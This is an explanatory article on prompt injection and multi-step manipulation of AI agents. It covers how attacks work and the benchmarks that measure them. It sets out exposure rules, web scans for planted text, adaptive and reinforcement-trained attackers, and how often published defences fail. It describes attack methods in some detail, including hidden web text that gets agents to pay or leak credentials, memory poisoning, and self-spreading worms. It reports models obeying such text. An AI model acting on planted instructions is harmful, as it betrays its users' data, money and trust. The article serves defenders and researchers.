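# Prompt injection and slow-burn manipulation of AI agents: how the attacks are changing and how to defend against them

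## How text that an agent reads can take over what it does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, a browser, files or payments. The model only produces text, and ordinary software runs the tools it calls and returns the results as text. Much of the returned text comes from strangers, because people use agents to handle incoming email, web pages and shared documents. Prompt injection is text that a third party places where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. Slow-burn manipulation means steering an agent to a harmful result through several steps or sessions that each look ordinary on their own. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 but still have no complete fix, because of how language models take in text.

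### One task, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to find Dana's email about the budget review and book the meeting Dana proposes. The model starts with a single long text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. From this it produces a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with given arguments. This first call searches the mailbox for messages from Dana about the budget review. The surrounding software runs the search and appends Dana's email to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the email, and produces a second tool call, which creates a calendar entry for Thursday at ten with Dana and Priya as guests. The software appends the calendar program's confirmation, and the model writes a short reply to the user.

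The time and the guest list came from Dana's email. That email is untrusted content, which means any text the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for. It is untrusted even if Dana is honest. Suppose the email also asks whoever books the meeting to send the user's calendar for the week to another address. The user doesn't want this, but the line is in the same text as the user's own request, and the agent has the tools to carry it out. A developer can't simply have the agent ignore every request in an email, because "Thursday at ten, and please include Priya" is also a request in an email, and the task depends on it.

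Developers put role tags around each piece of text a chat model receives, marking it as system, user, tool output or another role. By convention, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether these tags determine how a model represents text internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifier on text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, passages that read like a user's message but carried the tool-output tag scored 88% on "user" and 9% on "tool".

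The same measurement predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 single attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is good evidence that the tags act as a hint and don't enforce a boundary. The evidence comes from models whose activations outsiders can inspect, though, and a newer closed model may well keep roles apart better.

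### Why the database fix does not carry over

Security engineers recognised the pattern at once. On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a sentence inside a passage for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and do something else. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the flaw its name, after SQL injection. (The security company Preamble had already reported it privately to OpenAI in May of that year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*.)

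SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a query by inserting a visitor's entry, such as a surname, directly into the text of a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the surname early and add a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

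Willison hoped language models could do the same, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. One GPT-3 model already had such a pair, and it still followed commands in the data. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the parameterised approach looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

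A database parser can tell which characters of a query are command and which are value because SQL's grammar defines both. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Please include Priya" could be a fact about Dana's wishes or an order to the assistant, depending on who reads it and why. Passing instructions and data as separate parameters does not help if the software then turns both into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works with.

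Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, where an attacker's data overwrites a program's control state, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text becomes part of a web page's code. Engineers brought those flaws and SQL injection under control by changing the structure of the system rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a cure. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", and every attempt to mark text as data or train the model to prefer the right instructions is added on top of that. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged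 program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. On this view, designers should assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow, and should limit the damage those tools can do.

None of this proves that a complete fix is impossible. David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix the problem properly, and Willison's doubt was about the architecture of the time. But the burden of proof is now on anyone who offers a complete fix inside the model.

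In the earliest cases, the attacker was the person typing into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone else writes the hostile text. An application that looks things up for its user will fetch web pages, emails or code that anyone may have written, and an attacker can plant instructions there without ever using the application. The team demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, including text the user could not see. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and noted that an instruction copied into an application's memory could persist from one session to the next.

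Text can even take over a model's behavior by accident. In a June 2024 post collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison described a chatbot that someone had built on the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered in the voice of a gerbil, because its search had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt with instructions to play one.

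### Who is attacking whom

A defender needs to know which part of the agent's input an attacker controls. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, write the history of an agent as a series of four-part steps:

⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩

Here p is the user's request, a is the agent's action (usually a tool call), o is the observation that comes back, and r is the agent's reply to the user. In the meeting example, Dana's email is an observation.

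A third party who plants text replaces some of the agent's observations, while a malicious user replaces some of its prompts. Either attacker succeeds if the agent's resulting actions together accomplish the attacker's task. A malicious user can reach only their own copy of the agent, so the operator or some outsider bears the harm. Someone who plants text can reach the agents of many innocent users, which is why Jiang and colleagues regard planted text as the broader and more severe threat.

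The remaining threat is a counterpart, typically another company's agent, with which the user's agent has to converse. Its messages are observations too, but unlike the writer of a fixed web page, the counterpart can adapt each message to the agent's previous answers, and the agent has a legitimate reason to cooperate with it. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) presents 864 attacks of this kind in travel planning, real estate and insurance. In one, the outside agent argues that the user's agent should cancel the user's medical appointments because house hunting is stressful. Others use plausible questions to seek private details. For example, a property agent may need to know that the buyers want a guest room, but not who visits, how often and from which city.

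Gomaa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. When attackers had several turns of conversation, attacks on privacy succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and attacks on security in 2% to 60%. These rates are now dated, but the study also found that more capable models completed the user's task better and leaked more. A blanket rule against sharing information would make the agent useless, because these tasks require it to share some.

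Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the safety rules that its developer trained into it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, distinguish them by the adversary, who is the user in a jailbreak and, in a prompt injection, a third party whose interests conflict with those of the user or the model's owner. Willison, in a March 2024 post also in *Prompt injection*, instead defines prompt injection as an attack that relies on an application joining trusted and untrusted text. Goodside's translation trick fits that definition, even though the hostile text came from the user. Some writers include both senses by distinguishing direct injection (through the user's message) from indirect injection (through content the agent fetches). Work on agents mostly concerns the indirect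 kind.

A jailbreak asks for something the model should refuse to anyone, whereas an injected instruction may ask for something routine, such as sending a file, that would be fine if the user had asked for it. Training a model to recognise dangerous requests therefore addresses only part of the problem. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their test around these routine requests. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is an arbitrary, usually harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the attacker tries to get an agent that is booking a tutoring session to log somebody's blood pressure. Nothing in the instruction itself is alarming, so a model that resists does so because of where the instruction came from. If the goal were overtly malicious, the model might refuse because of either the source or the content, and the test could not show which.

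### Manipulation spread over many steps

*Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia for the software company Databricks, uses the informal name "slow-burn" for an attack that splits a malicious goal into small, ordinary steps. Research papers call these attacks long-horizon or multi-turn. AgentLAB contains 644 test cases of such attacks in 28 simulated environments, and its five attack types fall into three forms.

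One form is pressure over a conversation, in which a user makes a request that the agent would refuse if asked directly, but spreads it over a series of messages that each add some context or justification, until the agent carries it out. The pressure can also come from the agent's surroundings. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent told to favour low prices. Product descriptions and search results each nudge it slightly towards a particular brand, until it looks for that brand instead of low prices. A reviewer would not recognise any single description as an attack.

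Another form of attack combines actions that look harmless on their own. Reading an internal document, reading a confidential one, writing a summary and emailing a summary are all normal office work, but they become data theft in the order that Sinha and Zaharia describe, which ends with an email to an outside address. Kurakin and colleagues cite a starker case from earlier work, in which listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator but together make a ransomware attack. A malicious user can ask for such steps one by one, or a third party can plant text that links them to the user's task, so that the unwanted action looks like the natural next step.

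The last form is memory poisoning, in which an agent saves false information or instructions that affect its later sessions.

Slow-burn manipulation overlaps with prompt injection but is not a subtype of it, because prompt injection refers to how an instruction reaches the agent and slow-burn refers to how the harm builds up. The Databricks demonstration involved both, since an ordinary prompt injection, a single extra line in a shared checklist, was enough to cause the leak, which happened over several steps. A user who wears an agent down over twenty messages is using slow-burn manipulation without prompt injection. A defence that inspects incoming text, or inspects each action separately, may not stop a harmful sequence of permitted actions.

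### How studies measure attacks and defences

Most of the numbers in this field come from, or build on, one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces in which an agent has tools, data and a task to do. Each workplace has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The security cases are all the pairings of a user task with an attacker goal from the same workplace.

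| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The environment has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). This growth is one reason to check which version was used before comparing two scores.

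In each case, the hostile text appears where a stranger's text would normally be, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. When the agent has finished, a fixed piece of code checks the simulated world to see, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over having a second language model judge the outcome because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. AgentLAB uses a model as judge, which makes its long and varied attacks easier to score but the scores somewhat less reliable.

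AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. This rate has to be read alongside utility, because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. A weaker model can also have a low rate because it fails at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked, which is part of the reason more capable models were often easier to attack in the original 2024 results. To check for this, AgentDojo can also run each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it, which shows whether the agent is able to do it.

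An attack success rate should also be reported with the number of attempts, because the rate for a single attempt can greatly understate what a patient attacker could do. If an attacker may try k times, a case counts as lost when any one of the k attempts works. Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for an adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in coding tasks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for p = 4.7% gives 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly, presumably because some cases are much harder to break than others.

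How much a score means also depends on when the attacks were written. Static tests use attacks fixed before the defence was built, while adaptive attacks are revised in response to the defence or to earlier failures. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to support both, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but remains weak. Many later studies still ran only a fixed set of attacks, which overstated the protection. Kurakin and colleagues report that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025 while adaptive attacks still succeeded, so a near-zero score on AgentDojo's original attacks is now weak evidence that an agent is safe to deploy.

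## Finding where an agent is exposed, and what attackers have already tried

Defending an agent starts with three lists: every source of untrusted content it can read, every store of private data it can reach, and every action it can take that sends something out or changes something. An attack starts with a source on the first list and ends with an action on the third. If the aim is to steal private data, the attack also uses a store on the second list.

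### Listing what the agent can read, reach and do

Suppose the assistant that booked Dana's meeting has seven tools.

| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Reads private data | Sends or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Yes, from any sender | Yes | No |
| Open attachments and shared files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the calendar | Yes, through invitations | Yes | No |
| Open a web page | Yes | No | Yes, through the address it requests |
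| Create a calendar entry | No | No | Yes, guests receive it |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Delete mail | No | No | Yes |

Two entries in the last column are easy to miss because they look like reading and making a private note. Opening a web page can send a piece of the user's data to whoever runs the website, because the address the agent requests can contain that data. When the agent creates a calendar entry, the calendar program sends it to every guest.

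The list of sources takes the most searching. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attackers can plant instructions in the tools an assistant uses as well as in its data, and that an attack may need no input from the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 published attacks and incidents, which make a good checklist. The hostile text arrived by email, calendar invitation, shared document and web page, but also through a company's sales-enquiry form, a software project's issue tracker, a work ticket, the address of a link, an add-on file of instructions for the agent, and an outside server that supplied tools. Images can also carry hostile text.

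For private data, the list should cover everything the agent's credentials give it access to, which is often more than its designers had in mind. An assistant that signs in as its user can usually read whatever the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

The routes by which data can leave an agent may change even if nobody touches the agent. Salesforce's Agentforce, an agent for sales and customer records, could send data only to web domains on an approved list. In 2025 researchers found that one of those domains had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer records there. The inventory should therefore name who controls each permitted destination, and someone has to recheck it periodically.

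With the lists made, the defender can look for paths. All the text that the tools return goes into the same context, so any source can influence any later action in the session. The assistant above has four sources, three private stores and four actions. Deleting mail can't carry data out, so only three of the actions can be used to steal data, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible routes for theft. Another 4 × 4 = 16 routes run straight from a source to an action, and an attacker could use these to delete mail or send a false message without reading anything private. Taking away web browsing removes one source and one action, which cuts the counts to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and 3 × 3 = 9. The defender doesn't need to examine every route, but the counts show why removing a tool that few users need can be worth more than guarding it.

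Some paths unfold over time or pass through other agents. If the assistant can write to a shared document and later read it, that document belongs on both the first list and the last. So does a document that somebody else's agent reads.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two published rules shorten this exercise by listing combinations of capabilities to avoid. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to take, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

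The email assistant needs only two of its seven tools to have the whole trifecta. Reading mail exposes it to both private data and strangers' text, and sending mail lets it pass data to outsiders. Coding tools can acquire all three parts just as easily. Willison describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor attacked Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, by hiding instructions in tiny type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. The agent read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

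Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more ground. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a setting or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

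Meta's first example is an email assistant much like this one, which reads new mail from various senders, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. It combines A, B and C, so one of them has to be dropped. Without A, the agent would see only mail from senders the user trusts. It would miss most of the mail people want help with, and a trusted sender could still forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. Dropping B hardly makes sense, because the mail is the private data. The practical option is to drop C, so that the assistant writes drafts and proposes calendar entries, and the user sends them. The assistant must also stop opening web pages, or at least stop choosing the addresses, because a web request can carry data out.

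An assistant that can read and delete mail but has no way to send anything passes Willison's test, because no data can leave, but fails Meta's, because deleting mail changes state. Willison was writing about data theft, so a defender who uses the trifecta as a complete safety check will miss destroyed files, unwanted purchases and altered settings.

### Harm that passes both tests

Meta's diagram of the rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, marks every combination of two properties as "Safe", which is too generous. For example, an agent might read public comments on a shop's social media page (A) and post replies (C), with no access to private data. A planted comment might still lead it to post a scam link under the shop's name. Counting the shop's account as a sensitive system would add B, but then almost any tool worth attacking would add B too, and the rule would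 become a ban on combining A with C.

An agent with A and B can do harm through its user. If a planted line makes the assistant report the wrong bank details for an invoice, the user makes the bad payment without the agent sending anything. An agent may not need access to private data to cause this kind of harm. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from a company that sells web security, examined a copy of the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden text telling AI models that it was the official site. Zscaler asked 26 models to decide which sites to trust and gave them no payment tool. All of them rejected the fake when they could also see the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake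 page alone. Both are older models now. A user who relied on either answer could have typed a password into the wrong site.

The impact of an attack depends on the privileges of the person who reads the agent's summary, as well as on the agent's own. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, calls a browser AI that can only summarise "low-risk", since the impact grows with the AI's privileges. This common rule of thumb holds only for what the agent can do directly.

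The phrase "in one session" leaves another gap in Meta's rule. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday, in a session with A and B, and save a note about it. On Tuesday it could read the note in a new session with B and C. Each session follows the rule, but text from the hostile page has reached an agent that can act. Microsoft has observed such planted memories outside the laboratory. A defender who relies on the rule should treat anything saved during an untrusted session as an untrustworthy input to the next one.

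Both rules are also yes-or-no tests, so they don't distinguish a tool that can spend $3 from one that can empty an account. They also fit badly when an agent's job involves disclosing information. The travel and property agents that Gomaa and colleagues tested had to read an outsider's messages, know private facts about the user and reply, so they had all three properties by design.

The rules are still worth using because they take minutes to apply and catch the designs in which a single planted email can empty a mailbox. Meta fairly describes its version as a way to avoid the highest-impact consequences, but "Safe" is an overstatement.

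### What people have planted on the web

An inventory shows what could happen, but a defender also wants to know what attackers are doing. Published reports often blur the differences between planted text, attempted attacks and confirmed losses. Planted text is any text on a page that is addressed to a model and meant to direct it. It is an attempted attack if its author wants the model to do harm. A loss is confirmed only if a real agent obeyed the text and somebody was worse off.

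Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most careful public count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches by grouping similar ones and inspecting unclear ones by hand. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Those pages were on 285 hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000. They found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

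Very few of these aimed at theft. Khodayari and colleagues labelled each case by its apparent purpose, sometimes with more than one label:

| Apparent purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI agents | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
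| Promoting a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

In the Common Crawl data, website operators placed about 81% of the cases on their own sites. Much of this is a dispute between site owners and the companies that scrape them, but ordinary users' agents also read the text. Just 54 templates account for 95% of all the cases.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as code comments and the headers that a server sends with the page. A person who checks a site by looking at it will not find them, so the inventory should record what the software passes to the model.

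To test whether the injected text works, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, with each page in four formats. Models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). With plain text, which strips out the signs that a passage was hidden, the rate was 3.9% overall and reached 8% for small models. With the full server response it was 0.2%, but a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate partly reflects failed runs rather than resistance. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. Each model tried each page only once per format. None of the models had tools, so the results cover what a model writes, not what an agent would do.

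Google published a similar sweep, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The rest were largely pranks, business promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI away. Google also found a few injections aimed at data theft and some that told an agent to delete the user's files, and it judged both kinds unsophisticated. It saw no significant use of the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

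The most quoted figure from the post is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The rise is a reason to expect more of these attacks, but a defender can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

Security vendors describe the same material in stronger terms. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, wrote that attackers were actively weaponising injected web text. It described twelve cases, including a hidden request for a $5,000 payment and a page meant to trigger a purchase of running shoes. The most deliberate was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", found in December 2025, with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. One page of this kind held 24 injection attempts. Palo Alto Networks says it knows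 of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking system in use.

Unit 42 also reports that 14.2% of the injections it detected aimed to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many it detected. It grades severity by what the injected text instructs a model to do, so a single hidden line telling any model that reads it to delete its database counts as "critical". Google found similar lines, thought them unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to experiments or pranks. The two companies disagree more about how to classify these injections than about what is on the web. Both have a commercial interest in how the threat is seen. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells products that detect injected text and lists them in the report, while Google sells an assistant that it wants customers to see as well defended.

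None of these scans covers email inboxes, the route that matters most to an email assistant. Common Crawl also skips most social media and pages behind a login, and a website can show hostile text only to AI agents while giving the archive a clean page. Eight pages in a million is therefore a minimum for well-known phrases on the open web, and it doesn't measure how often a company's staff receive hostile email.

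### From planted text to lost money

The other campaign in Zscaler's report comes closer to a working fraud. Someone built a website that posed as documentation for programming software and got it to rank high in searches for that software. They used hidden text to tell AI agents that buying a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency, would fix an error. Zscaler found ten related sites. SC Media quotes Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, who suspects that the sums of $1 to $5 were kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

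Zscaler then built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 models, in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The report does not give the number of attempts per model, so more of them might pay over repeated attempts. It also does not identify any agent that paid outside the sandbox. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the site, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier attacks. The site showed its payment buttons to human visitors too, so even a $3 payment could have come from a person.

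The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler's own report documents none. Summing vendors' counts would exaggerate the problem further, because the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

Even when money has been lost, the cause needs checking. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial impact to November 2024, when an AI agent called Freysa released $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try to persuade the agent to release its prize fund. The winner was a user of the agent, and no third party had planted anything. Brodt and colleagues also cite the loss of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from a trading bot called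 AIXBT. The headline of one of their sources attributes that loss to a hacker's unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard, which would have let the hacker control the bot without hiding instructions in a web page.

### How far published attacks have gone

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" is now too small a name. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malicious software, and divide an attack into seven stages borrowed from the study of computer intrusions:

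1. Hostile text enters the model's context.
2. It gets past the model's safety training or other restrictions.
3. It probes what the agent can reach.
4. It persists beyond a single exchange.
5. It fetches fresh orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. It achieves the attacker's goal.

An attack may skip stages. Of the three cases from 2023, none had four or more. Seven of the twelve from 2024 did, and so did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026: nine with four stages and six with five. No attack had more than five. (For the whole period the study's table gives 22 such cases, its abstract "at least twenty-one".)

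These figures do not show that criminals' attacks are getting longer. Brodt and colleagues chose "prominent" incidents and studies and describe no sampling method, and most of the 36 are demonstrations by security researchers. An elaborate attack on a famous product is also more likely to become prominent than a simple one.

The scoring also makes short attacks look long. In EchoLeak, a June 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, one email could make the assistant leak company data without the user clicking anything. Brodt and colleagues count four stages: the email arrives, Copilot automatically mixes it with internal documents, the email stays in the mailbox where a later search can retrieve it, and the data leaves. They count the third stage as persistence, even though ordinary emails also stay in the mailbox.

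The stages are more useful as questions about each path in an inventory. Can text from this source still reach the agent next week? Can it copy itself into something another agent will read? Can it send the agent back to a page the attacker can change? Researchers have demonstrated all three. In March 2024 a demonstration worm called Morris II made email assistants copy its instructions into outgoing messages. In October 2024 a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it return to an outside page for new instructions. Some of these stages can't work against an agent that has no long-term memory, or that can't write where other agents read, however its model behaves.

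So far the crude text on the open web and the elaborate demonstrations have mostly come from different people, but that may be changing. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found that criminals on closed forums were discussing prompt injection, developing tools for it and advertising them for sale. Some of the plans involved calendar invitations and malicious advertising. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks. But a working tool would give its buyers the skill that Google found missing from most of the hostile pages it saw.

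## Estimating how attackers will adapt

Almost all the hostile text that researchers have found on the web stays the same whether or not any agent obeys it. The tools that criminals have begun to advertise could instead try an attack, check the result and try again. How much this helps attackers depends on what they learn from each attempt and how many attempts they can make. A defender needs to know both before applying a published success rate to their own agent.

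### From fixed text to attacks that a model revises

AgentDojo came with several fixed attacks, which need no feedback, but they have become less effective. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ran six fixed attacks on 949 AgentDojo cases. The best succeeded in 23.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none succeeded in more than 1.6% against GPT-5-nano. Both are small models from 2025.

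An attacker can also have a second language model rewrite the text after each failure. One common method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), develops the promising versions and drops the others. It needs only the target's responses, so it works on models whose internals are secret. Google DeepMind used TAP and similar methods to test Gemini in 2025. SecurityWeek reported that adapting the attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases. It also reported that TAP's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% to 53.6% after Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks like these. Google DeepMind (2025) conceded that no model is completely immune, and said its goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex".

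In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere showed how badly fixed tests could mislead. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each one with the method they thought most likely to beat it, and put no tight limit on computing power. Two of the twelve were defences against jailbreaks, and attacks on those succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases. The other ten were defences against prompt injection:

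| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats trusted text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
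| Screens text with a separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for tampering | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Runs a hidden check for tampering | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested most of them on whatever benchmark each defence's developers had used.

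The tests also gave the attacker a lot of help. The search program used against the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it could tell when a failed attempt had come close. A company that runs its own classifier has no reason to show either to a stranger. Keeping a defense's design secret helped less. The attack on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how MELON works, and in 95% with full knowledge.

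Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, but they did not try to measure how much effort breaking it would take. A defender therefore can't use their results to estimate how many emails a real attacker would have to send.

### Attackers that train on success and failure

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, can train a model to specialise in writing prompt injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, a system that uses this method to test defences that had held up well against fixed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues credit RL-Hammer with successful injections into GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the best models of the time. Such training needs no feedback beyond whether each attempt worked. *PISmith* (2026) describes another trained attacker that relies on the same yes-or-no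 signal and has no access to the target's internals.

The attacking model used by Chen and colleagues has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it could make up to 260 attempts at each case.

| Target | Best fixed attack | Trained attacker, up to 260 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
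| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (144 banking cases, extra filter) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

A fixed attack gets only one attempt, so the difference between the columns includes the effects of both repeated attempts and training.

Chen and colleagues also attacked the Meta SecAlign defence and succeeded in 21.9% of cases, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues' attacker could read everything the agent wrote in response, while Chen and colleagues' trained attacker learned only whether the attack had worked and whether the agent had finished the user's task. The studies also differed in search method and budget, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, a defender who finds two very different success rates for the same defence should first check what feedback each attacker received.

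This study suggests that task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent is under attack. GPT-5-nano completed 80% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking it and 90% under the trained attack. The training had rewarded attacks that left the user's task intact, and a user whose task succeeded has little reason to check for an attack. But an outsider who emails someone else's assistant normally can't see whether the user's task succeeded, so an attacker would have to practise on a copy of the agent to get this feedback.

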